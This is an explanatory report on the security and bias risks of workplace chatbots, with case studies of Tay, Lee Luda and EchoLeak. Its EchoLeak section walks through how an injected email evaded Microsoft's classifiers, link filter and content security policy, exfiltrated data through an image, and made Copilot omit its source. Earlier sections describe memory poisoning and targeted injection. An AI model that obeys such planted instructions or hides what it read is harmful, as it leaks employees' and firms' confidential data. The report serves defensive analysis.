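# Security and bias risks of chatbots deployed inside organisations

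## How a workplace chatbot is built and where it can be corrupted

An internal chatbot is a conversational AI system that an organisation runs for its own staff or processes, usually with access to internal data. Staff type questions in ordinary language and the system answers from the organisation's files. Gkinko and Elbanna's *Hope, tolerance and empathy* studied an early one at a large financial company between 2019 and 2021. It changed passwords, found forms and policies, and opened a ticket with a human when the conversation failed. Newer systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive. They also summarise mail, draft documents, explain pay and leave rules, and question or rank job applicants.

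Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. Those figures cover every kind of AI, but much of the use resembles what a staff chatbot does. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 49% of workplace users turn to AI for search or research. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, had passed 30 million paid seats by July, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). A seat is a licence, and its holder may never open the product. In October, Microsoft gave growth rates for daily users but no new user numbers, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

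An attacker can manipulate a workplace chatbot into leaking data or giving false answers. The chatbot can also treat people unequally without any attack. Both risks depend largely on the text the model works from and who helped write it.

### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the chatbot, "How much parental leave do I get?" The model did not learn this firm's leave policy in training, so the software around it assembles a long text called the context, which contains everything the model receives before it writes an answer.

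The context opens with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions for how the model should behave in every conversation. A staff chatbot's prompt might tell it to answer only from current HR policy, name the document it used, and refer individual disputes to a person. The firm's administrators and the chatbot's vendor can both change this text, and the vendor may add standing instructions of its own. Employees cannot edit it, but they can often get the model to repeat it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a collection of attacks on commercial products, points this out and notes that the system prompt sits inside the same trust boundary as the user's message. A password stored there is therefore effectively available to staff.

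The next part is the question, which the employee controls, along with whatever the software attaches to it. Rehberger notes that Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager. An administrator maintains those details in the staff directory. They help the chatbot answer a question about leave, since the entitlement may depend on the employee's role, but they also allow it to treat two people differently.

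The system then looks for the policy by searching a store of documents, the knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question and adding them to the context. Engineers call this step retrieval and the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Typically, software has already cut the documents into passages and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and pastes the best of them into the context. Microsoft says Copilot does this lookup through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to the firm's mail, files and calendars.

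The search runs under the employee's permissions. Microsoft states that Copilot cannot reach data the user has no right to open, so the leave question should not turn up a colleague's medical certificate. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes an on/off control that lets the user exclude work data altogether.

Permissions control who may read a document, though, and do not verify that its author is trustworthy. A colleague with write access to a shared folder can change the leave policy, or leave an outdated draft there without meaning any harm. A supplier, such as the insurer that runs the benefits scheme, can send a brochure that someone in HR uploads. An outsider can email the employee, and because the employee is allowed to read that inbox, the chatbot can retrieve the email. EchoLeak, an attack that security researchers demonstrated against Copilot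 in 2025, began with such an email.

Many assistants also have a memory, which stores notes about a user for use in later conversations. A note might record that an employee works in the Dublin office. The user can add or delete notes, but the assistant also writes them, so anyone whose text it processes has a way to plant one. In 2024, Rehberger demonstrated that a website, document or image could make ChatGPT store an instruction that sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. Rehberger reports no victims. The planted note remained after the original conversation ended, so closing the malicious web page would not have stopped the leak.

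The model receives all of this as one text and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The vendor can change the model's behaviour by retraining it or switching to a new version. An operator can sometimes train it further on company material, which gives whoever wrote that material some influence too. Users' chats do not necessarily change the model. Microsoft says that prompts, responses and data from Microsoft Graph do not train Copilot's foundation models, which prevents users from altering those models through chats, as they did in 2016 with Tay, a public Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations.

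The application then displays the answer, and at this step ordinary product code matters as much as the model. If the application loads images automatically, a manipulated model can write an image address with private data appended, and loading the image sends that data to the server's owner. This is one form of exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of confidential data to an outsider. Rehberger reported the flaw in eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors and administrators decide whether the application loads images and links from unknown sites, so they can prevent this leak even if the model can still be manipulated.

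Finally, the system stores the exchange. Copilot keeps it in the user's chat history, which the user can delete. Administrators can view stored interactions and set how long the firm keeps them. These logs are investigators' best chance of reconstructing an attack, but they can also expose employees' private information. For example, a question about parental leave may reveal a pregnancy that the employee has mentioned to nobody at work.

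### Instructions and data in one stream

Security engineers have already dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, in databases. A website that looks up a customer by name sends its database a command in the language SQL. If the programmer builds the command by inserting the visitor's typed name directly into its text, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will execute it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with an empty slot and supplying the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and never as a command.

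A database has separate mechanisms for executing commands and storing values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under an initial, explained this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. The model receives the system prompt, the leave policy and a stranger's email as one sequence. A sentence in the email that looks like an instruction may therefore shift the prediction just as an instruction from the operator would.

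Developers try to rebuild the boundary by training models to prioritise the operator's text, wrapping outside material in markers, and running detectors over incoming documents. David C grants that these measures make attacks harder, but objects that they only make success less likely, whereas a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. If a filter blocks one wording of an attack, there are endless others for an attacker to try. Rehberger had reached the same view a year earlier, writing that developers can get precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but that no deterministic fix exists for prompt injection.

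Both are judging language models as they now work. A different design might change the verdict, and a model with no internal boundary could still have boundaries around it. David C prefers to compare the chatbot to a "confused deputy", a program with broad rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting on their behalf. For example, an outsider who emails an employee cannot open the firm's HR files, but the chatbot working for that employee may be able to. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. Under that rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could no longer search the HR files. The rule is sound, but it makes these assistants much less useful, because firms buy them in large part to combine mail with files.

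### Injection and poisoning

Preamble, a security company, reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and Willison named it prompt injection later that year. In a direct prompt injection, a user types text meant to override the operator's instructions. An employee might tell the leave chatbot to forget its rules and list who else in the team has booked leave. If retrieval enforces access permissions, the attack reveals little that the employee could not have looked up, apart from the system prompt.

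Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous for an employer than direct injection. The attacker puts instructions in an email, document or web page that the chatbot processes for an innocent user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV, unaware that the applicant has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant does this without access to the recruiter's system.

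Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in a chatbot's training data, knowledge base or memory. The material need not contain any instruction. For example, if an attacker planted a forged policy page that gave parental leave as six weeks instead of twenty-six, the model would follow its system prompt exactly and still misinform the employee. If the planted page also contains a command, the attack is both data poisoning and indirect injection.

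*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks against retrieval systems by the point where each attack first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker plants material before retrieval. Attackers extract private content in another 16 and tamper with the search in five, and in one the attack works purely through instructions in retrieved text. These counts reflect what researchers study and do not measure how often real attackers use each method. The defence research is more worrying, because only four of its 56 papers concentrate on the knowledge base, where most of the studied attacks begin.

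### Three sources of bias

A chatbot is biased when it systematically treats people or options differently in ways the task does not justify. Giving Irish and German employees different leave figures because the law differs is correct, but advising a father and a mother with the same entitlement to take different amounts of leave is biased.

That difference could come from the model's training data. Text about parental leave mostly concerns mothers, and a model trained on it may answer as if a father wants two weeks of leave. In that case, nobody at the firm chose the bias, and other customers of the same vendor would probably see it too.

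It could equally come from how the operator designed the conversation. A system prompt might tell the chatbot to mention the shortest option first, or to ask about family plans before answering. Even an even-handed model would then produce improper questions.

An attacker may also have planted the bias. A supplier could add a line to a brochure so that the chatbot recommends that supplier's insurance to everyone who asks about leave. Xu and colleagues list an experiment in which attackers tampered with the encoder, the component that computes embeddings, so that retrieval itself introduced demographic bias. Attackers can also target one person. Copilot has the user's name and job title, so Rehberger could write an injected instruction that took effect only when a particular person opened the email. That too was a demonstration, but it means that an auditor who tests a chatbot from their own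 account might find nothing wrong.

These faults can look identical on the screen but need very different remedies. Rewriting the system prompt will not remove a poisoned brochure, and replacing the model will not fix a badly written prompt. An investigator can narrow down the cause by repeating the question with one detail changed, such as the employee's sex, then repeating that test with retrieval and memory switched off, and again with a bare system prompt.

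### Willingness to engage

Willingness to engage is whether people use a chatbot, rely on its answers and share information with it. Researchers measure it by behaviour or by stated intention, and the two can differ. An employee may say in a survey that the chatbot has no credibility left, but still use it the next day because HR is slow to answer the phone.

Use, reliance and disclosure can change separately. An employee uses the chatbot by asking it about leave, relies on it by setting a return date from its answer without checking the handbook, and discloses information by telling it about a pregnancy. A leak of chat logs might end disclosure without affecting harmless questions about opening hours. A bias that nobody notices changes none of the three. A wrong leave figure should reduce reliance first, and some of that reduction would be healthy, since employees ought to check an answer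 that affects their pay.

Gkinko and Elbanna interviewed 41 people, 37 of them users of the chatbot, and found that staff kept using it despite wrong answers. Many blamed their own phrasing. One said, "I'm not mad at the bot, I just feel sorry for the bot." Only users with nothing but strong negative feelings gave up. Another interviewee kept using the chatbot but relied on it less, going elsewhere for the information after a poor answer. A wrong answer from an IT helpdesk chatbot like this one wastes a few minutes, so staff may not be as patient with a chatbot that gets their leave or salary wrong.

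Low or falling use is also weak evidence of distrust on its own. Gallup reports that 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI, while 32% use it at least a few times a week. Within organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are 1.7 times as likely to be frequent users. An employee who doesn't use the leave chatbot may distrust it after hearing about a data leak, or may have a manager who never mentioned it.

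## Tay: a chatbot corrupted by the people who talked to it

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay had no access to company files and predates the large language models behind today's staff chatbots. It is still the standard example of users corrupting a chatbot by talking to it, although the evidence for how they did so is weaker than most accounts suggest.

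### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft wanted Tay to be a bot that people would chat to for fun. The company already ran one in China, XiaoIce, which had 20 million registered users. It built Tay on the same technology and gave it the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24, according to Neff and Nagy (2016) in *Talking to Bots*. Its developers started it off with anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Tay was then supposed to learn from its users. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

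A few hours after the launch, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database. Users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, swapped screenshots and tips for making Tay repeat offensive statements. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust. The public account, which Microsoft ran, also harmed a real person by calling Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already endured a long harassment campaign, a "whore".

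In its first statement, on 24 March, Microsoft said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". It apologised the next day in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. A week later the account came back online, and Microsoft quickly shut it down again.

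Microsoft spoke more frankly about Tay two years later. Eric Horvitz, who ran its research and AI work, said in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018) that the company hadn't planned for how Tay would perform in the open world. His staff had found that even cruder chatbots usually blocked a list of offensive words, while Tay had no limits on what it would learn and build on.

### Echoing and learning

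The day after the launch, Walker (2016) pointed out two problems with Tay. The first was a badly chosen feature that made Tay post whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". This echo did not change the system, so it would not have affected Tay's replies to other users. The second was that Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from conversations. A chatbot that learns this way is open to data poisoning, because it can carry one user's words into its replies to others.

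The case that Tay was mostly repeating what users told it to say is strong. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), by the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer, argues that users dictated almost every objectionable tweet. Attackers gave Tay a sentence to repeat, then posted a screenshot of only its last message so that it looked spontaneous. Ottenheimer had looked through tens of thousands of tweets but published only a small, non-random sample and no count. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), the doctoral student Russell Thomas traced the "repeat after me" command to AIML, a language for writing chatbot rules that dates from the 1990s. Thomas concluded that Microsoft had reused an old set of rules and failed to remove this one. That is plausible, but Thomas did not have access to Tay's code.

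Dictation does not explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. The Verge, in a passage that Zeus News reproduces, agreed that many of the nastiest ones copied users but found that some odd ones came unprompted. When someone asked, in an otherwise banal conversation, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Fortune presents this tweet as something Tay picked up from the trolls. Ottenheimer regards it as one of a few illogical sequences that journalists had to hunt for.

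Neither reading is certain. Nobody dictated the Gervais sentence, but Tay could have assembled it from the public data it started with. The same doubt applies to an exchange that New America quotes, in which someone asked whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answered, "It was made up". Convincing evidence of learning would be a phrase that one group of users fed in and that Tay later produced for someone who had not supplied it. There appears to be no published example of this, and no count of how many offensive tweets came from the echo and how many from learning. The echo certainly accounts for many of the worst tweets, and Microsoft's own review gives some reason to think that learning contributed. The popular story that Twitter taught a chatbot racism in a day is overstated, because how much Tay learned from users in its 16 hours is unknown.

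The difference affects how such a system has to be repaired. Microsoft could have stopped Tay from echoing users by deleting one command. If Tay had also learned from abusive messages, Microsoft would have had to find and remove that material or go back to an earlier version.

### Whose views were they?

New America notes that headlines repeatedly labelled Tay a neo-Nazi. Ordinary users also tended to treat it as a character. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that humanity had ruined, while others saw it as a threat and invoked the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy did not measure how common each reaction was.

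Some scholars have since objected that both headline writers and users misread Tay's output. They argue that Tay could not think, so it meant nothing by its statements, and that observers mistook a compilation of other people's phrases for Tay's own views. Neff and Nagy similarly argue that people treated Tay as an objective reflection of society, although its technical abilities gave them no reason to.

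The objection is clearly right about dictated tweets, because the opinion belonged to whoever typed it. But the output was not harmless, since Quinn still received the insult and Microsoft still published it. The objection moves responsibility from the chatbot to the people who wrote the text and the company that relayed it. Lee's apology blamed the attackers, while several designers and journalists whom Neff and Nagy cite blamed Microsoft for releasing an easily abused bot on a platform known for harassment.

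### Lee Luda and the private messages

South Korea had a similar scandal five years later, but the chatbot's offensive sentences came from a different source than Tay's. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021).

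Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, which analysed people's relationships from their chats on the messaging service KakaoTalk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's data protection regulator found that the company had trained its chatbot Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people. The regulator also found that Luda answered by selecting a message from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties.

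The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reports that when the subject of lesbians came up, Luda replied, "I really hate them, they look disgusting". Going by the regulator's account of the database, a real woman had probably once typed that sentence, perhaps about something else. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, rejected the comparison with Tay because Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. If so, users could steer Luda towards an offensive sentence but had not added that sentence to its database.

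Scatter Lab, the company behind Luda, also used a remedy that people had proposed for Tay, a blacklist of terms. The AI commentator Azeem Azhar had said in 2016 that such a list "wouldn’t have been too hard" to create (quoted in Ingram). In the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chae, 2021), the company explains that it gathered banned words during a six-month pilot with some 2,000 people, but that 820,000 people then used the bot and found ways around the list. A word filter also doesn't help with a sentence like "I don't like that person", which may be harmless or bigoted depending on the question before it.

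Some of the privacy failures are better documented than others. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training, and that it had left 1,431 messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, between October 2019 and January 2021. These messages included 22 first names and 34 locations. It is less clear whether Luda itself recited private details to strangers. Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, relays reports that real names and bank account numbers had appeared. The company told Chae that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or masked.

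Scatter Lab announced on 11 January 2021 that it was suspending the service. On 28 April the regulator ordered it to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, in the form of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. The total came to about 170 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages the company used. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that nobody could have guessed from this that their messages would go into a chatbot.

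On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded plaintiffs in a civil case against Scatter Lab up to 400,000 won each. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised identities sufficiently and that the training counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee (2025) reported that July in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

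Scatter Lab, meanwhile, officially launched a second version of Luda on 27 October 2022. The company said it had discarded the old database, and the new version generated sentences instead of reusing human ones. It also detected and penalised abusive users. According to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, the company reported that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe. If that rate held in ordinary use, a million replies would include about 4,400 unsafe ones.

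### What users did next

The best record of how people treated Luda comes from a fan forum. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines 639 screenshots that users posted there in the first eight days of January 2021. In 16% of the posts, the user was warm to Luda in the chat but mocked it or turned negative in the post's title. Another 8% were warm in both places, and 10% mainly expressed surprise at how human it seemed. For more than half, the researchers could not tell the user's attitude.

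Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, reused 609 of the same chats, which three Korean speakers had labelled for an earlier study according to what each user was trying to do:

| Purpose of the chat | Number |
|---|---|
| No test, casual conversation | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" the bot | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
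| Extracting private information | 20 |

About half of these users were probing or manipulating the bot in some way. That figure cannot be generalised to all of Luda's users, because fans chose which chats to post, and screenshots of ordinary chats attract little attention. It does show that abuse and curiosity coexisted with affection, even among people interested enough to join a forum about the bot.

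Opponents of the service ran a hashtag campaign demanding that Scatter Lab shut it down. Users of Science of Love protested that the company had taken their conversations, and about 300 people had joined a group lawsuit by late January, according to Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. People whose love messages had been used to build the bot had a very different grievance from those who had only read an offensive reply. Other people wrote to the company because they missed Luda. One said that it had congratulated them on their birthday when even their parents had not. The company chose which letters to mention, but the contrast between these letters and the protests is believable.

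Scatter Lab's chatbots were in demand after the relaunch. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports that they had two million users in total, and that users spent an average of 16 minutes a day with Luda. Scatter Lab had also announced that weekly conversation per user rose by about 40% against "the previous model", but the original Luda had been offline for 21 months, so the comparison was presumably with a trial version of the new bot. These figures don't measure how many of the original users came back, or how many of the new ones had heard of the scandal.

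There is even less evidence for Tay. Its account had 189,000 followers at the end of April 2016, weeks after the shutdown, which suggests people were curious, but following the account did not involve using the chatbot. Microsoft replaced Tay with a bot called Zo. There seems to be no study of whether people who had seen Tay fail avoided Zo or trusted other chatbots less. Evidence on spillover, the transfer of a judgement about one AI system to others, therefore has to come from experiments.

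### From a public bot to a staff chatbot

Talking to a typical internal chatbot does not immediately change its model, but employees can influence it more slowly, for example through the feedback button. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta collected users' feedback on BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot, to improve later ones. An employer or its vendor could do the same with staff ratings. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells employees that they can carry ten unused days of leave into next year. They will like that answer and may click the thumbs-up. If the operator then trains the next version on highly rated answers, the error becomes more likely, even without a deliberate attack. In a small firm where a dozen people rate answers each month, one team could also do this on purpose. There seems to be no documented workplace case, but it could happen wherever the operator treats approval as evidence of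 accuracy.

The risk of reusing chat logs for training applies more directly to employers, and Luda is the better example of it. An employee who mentions a pregnancy while asking about leave does so to get an answer, just as Science of Love's users submitted their messages to get advice. Removing names would protect that employee less than it protects a stranger among 600,000, because colleagues may recognise the only engineer in the Dublin office who is expecting a baby. Generating new sentences, as the second Luda does, makes a chatbot less likely to repeat a message word for word, but a language model can still reproduce passages from its training data. An employer that never trains on the logs avoids this risk but still has to protect the logs.

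Chatbots used inside organisations mostly do not face the anonymous crowd that Tay did. Neff and Nagy observe that functionally similar code behaved acceptably as XiaoIce on less public Chinese networks but became abusive among American Twitter users. The comparison was not controlled, but it supports the idea that the setting matters as much as the software. Staff normally log in under their own names, their employer can read the logs, and they would get little attention for sharing a screenshot of the HR chatbot swearing. This protection weakens when outsiders can also write to the system. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and learns from those conversations would again be learning from strangers, who each have something to gain.

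Thousands of people could see Tay's tweets, and the public outcry helped force Microsoft to act within a day. A staff chatbot answers people privately, one at a time, so an error such as a wrong figure for carried-over leave could go unnoticed until someone's holiday request is refused.

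## EchoLeak: one email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by emailing someone who used it. The attacker needed no access to Copilot, whereas Tay's attackers had to talk to the chatbot. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. They demonstrated that it could leak confidential data, but nobody is known to have used it against a real firm. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

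Nearly all the technical detail comes from an account by the discoverers at Aim, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study from George Washington University. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their analysis is useful but doesn't independently confirm Aim's findings.

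### An outsider, an employee and an ordinary question

The attacker in this scenario has no account at the target firm. Copilot answers only signed-in employees, but anyone can email an employee. The attacker's email is plain text with no attachment or malware, so the firm's mail filters are unlikely to stop it.

Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can read, including email, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. EchoLeak was a zero-click attack because the targeted employee did not have to click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email.

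Retrieval matches passages by meaning, so an email about one subject will surface only for questions close to that subject. Ravia describes two ways around this, either sending many emails or sending one long email that the software will cut into many passages. Aim chose the long email, presented each part as a guide to a common staff topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the malicious instructions in every part. An employee who asked about parental leave could retrieve the attacker's text along with the real policy.

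Aim had also considered a subtler method, which was to garble copies of a passage by swapping or adding a few characters. A language model can still read the garbled text, but its embedding can change a great deal. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. The researchers did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not target the garbled copies precisely. The version without garbled text worked for questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

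### The safeguards, one at a time

Microsoft had anticipated emails containing injected instructions and ran classifiers, programs trained to recognise such instructions, meant to block them before they reached the model. Aim got past the classifiers by phrasing its instructions as requests to the email's recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Business emails are full of requests to find a figure or check a file, and a classifier that blocked them all would make Copilot useless for email. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks for training a classifier.

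The attacker then needed a way to get the data out. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not email it to the attacker. Aim instead had the model write a link to the attacker's server with the confidential data in the web address, so that clicking the link would send the data to that server.

Microsoft also had a safeguard against this, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before showing them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised only the usual one, so a link in a less common form got through. The attack now worked, but only if the employee clicked the link.

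Images load automatically, so using one instead of a link removed the need for a click. The filter had the same gap for images as for links. The next obstacle for Aim was the page's content security policy, in which Microsoft listed about thirty addresses from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

The rule worked as designed, but the list included whole families of Microsoft sites. Aim searched them for a service that would fetch something from an outside address on request. It first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Teams that required no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the rule allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the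 confidential data still in the address. The rule applied only to the browser's requests, so it did not stop Microsoft's own servers from contacting the attacker's.

Only the classifier's failure came from a weakness specific to language models. The incomplete link filter and the overly permissive Teams service were conventional web security mistakes, and Microsoft could correct both without making the model harder to manipulate. Aim's researchers placed more blame on the model, telling Fortune (2025) that EchoLeak came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents, comparable to the software weaknesses that let attackers take over computers in the 1990s. They have a point, because even with a corrected filter an outsider could still influence Copilot's answers, though without receiving any data.

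### Why the employee saw nothing wrong

Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted an employee to a strange email. Aim asked the recipient in its email never to refer to the message, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Few people would report that to the security team.

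The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information available, so the attacker did not need to know what the firm kept in its files. According to Ravia, that information could be anything in the context, including retrieved documents, the chat history, and details such as the user's name. Suppose an employee tells Copilot about a medical condition and later in the same conversation asks how much leave they can take. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email in response to the second question, and the medical condition is sent out in the image address, even though the answer about leave could be correct.

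### LLM scope violation

Aim called its technique an "LLM scope violation". By Ravia's definition, this happens when instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the instructions came from an outsider's email and the data belonged to the firm. This is the confused deputy problem described earlier.

Ravia argues that prompt injection is too broad a category to defend against and that a narrower name would help. The precedent is the buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data than a section of memory can hold. Once engineers had distinguished overflows in a region of memory called the stack, they could build a specific protection against them.

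Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, doubted that the pattern was new or needed a term, since every prompt injection exploits the model's inability to separate trusted from untrusted text. Willison is right about the mechanism, but the term might still help defenders, who could look for emails from outside the organisation that refer to material they don't contain, whether or not they mention an AI. However, a customer who writes "please use the prices in your latest quotation" also refers to such material, so a detector would struggle to distinguish that request from an attack. Aim also had a commercial reason to define a new category, since Ravia's article advertises the company's protection against scope violations.

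### Five months to a fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months on reverse engineering, according to Fortune, and reported a working attack in January 2025. The Decoder reports that Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, but new problems surfaced in May, and Aim held back publication until Microsoft had dealt with them. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

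Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune that it had addressed it "before our customers were impacted", and Aim knew of no affected customers either. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that three days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft is well placed to know, since the leaked data would have passed through its Teams service. However, outsiders cannot verify its claim, and few customers would complain about an attack designed to go unnoticed.

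### Why the severity scores differ

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula that combines several ratings. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without an account, special conditions or any action by the victim.

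Microsoft and the database gave different ratings for scope and integrity. Scope, which is unrelated to Aim's term, describes whether a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's authority. Microsoft rated the flaw as causing such harm, and the database did not. Integrity describes whether an attacker can alter information. Microsoft rated that impact low, and the database rated it as none. Under the formula, changing the scope rating alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low integrity impact raises it to 9.3.

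The catalogue entry that GCVE reproduces gives the ratings without the reasoning. Microsoft may have treated Copilot as a separate component from the mailboxes and files, whereas the database may have treated them all as a single product. Microsoft's ratings fit the attack better, because Copilot's flaw exposed data that other Microsoft services held and the attacker could alter an answer at least enough to remove a source. Neither score measures how likely an attack was or how much damage one caused.

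### Was EchoLeak the first?

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in real use. They describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. But EchoLeak had no confirmed breach either. It can only be the first if demonstrations count, and researchers had already demonstrated several such attacks.

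The closest earlier attack also targeted Copilot. In February 2024, Rehberger showed Microsoft that a malicious email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox for other messages and put their contents into a link, encoded in invisible characters. In the demonstrations, described in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, the stolen data included sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace messaging service. This attack reached further than EchoLeak in one respect, because the attacker could choose which email Copilot looked up, while EchoLeak took data already in Copilot's context. But the victim had to use Copilot on the malicious message and then click the link.

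Rehberger's first report covered only the invisible characters, and Microsoft had closed it within a day as low severity. Microsoft took up the issue after seeing the complete attack, and by July the demonstrations no longer worked. Rehberger noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links, but Microsoft did not answer a request for details of the fix.

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported a similar problem in Slack AI, which answers questions from a firm's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with an account in the firm's workspace who posts instructions in a public channel that nobody else has joined. A colleague has saved an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. When the colleague asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both messages and shows a fake error with a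 link to log in again. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker. Slack AI's answer cited only the colleague's note, although in another test it did cite the attacker's message.

Slack at first considered the evidence insufficient and replied that any member of a workspace is meant to be able to search its public channels. This explained access to the attacker's message but did not address the theft of a key from a private channel. Salesforce, Slack's owner, later told Candid.Technology that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

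Stealing data through images was an even older technique. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how, in 2023, text on a web page could make Microsoft's public chatbot leak the conversation through an image. Microsoft's fix included a rule on permitted domains. Later that year, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger and two collaborators got around a similar rule at Google by sending the data through a Google service that the rule allowed. EchoLeak similarly sent data through Teams.

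| Demonstration | What the attacker needed | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Text on a web page | Use the chatbot on that page |
| Google Bard, 2023 | A shared document | Bring the document into the chat |
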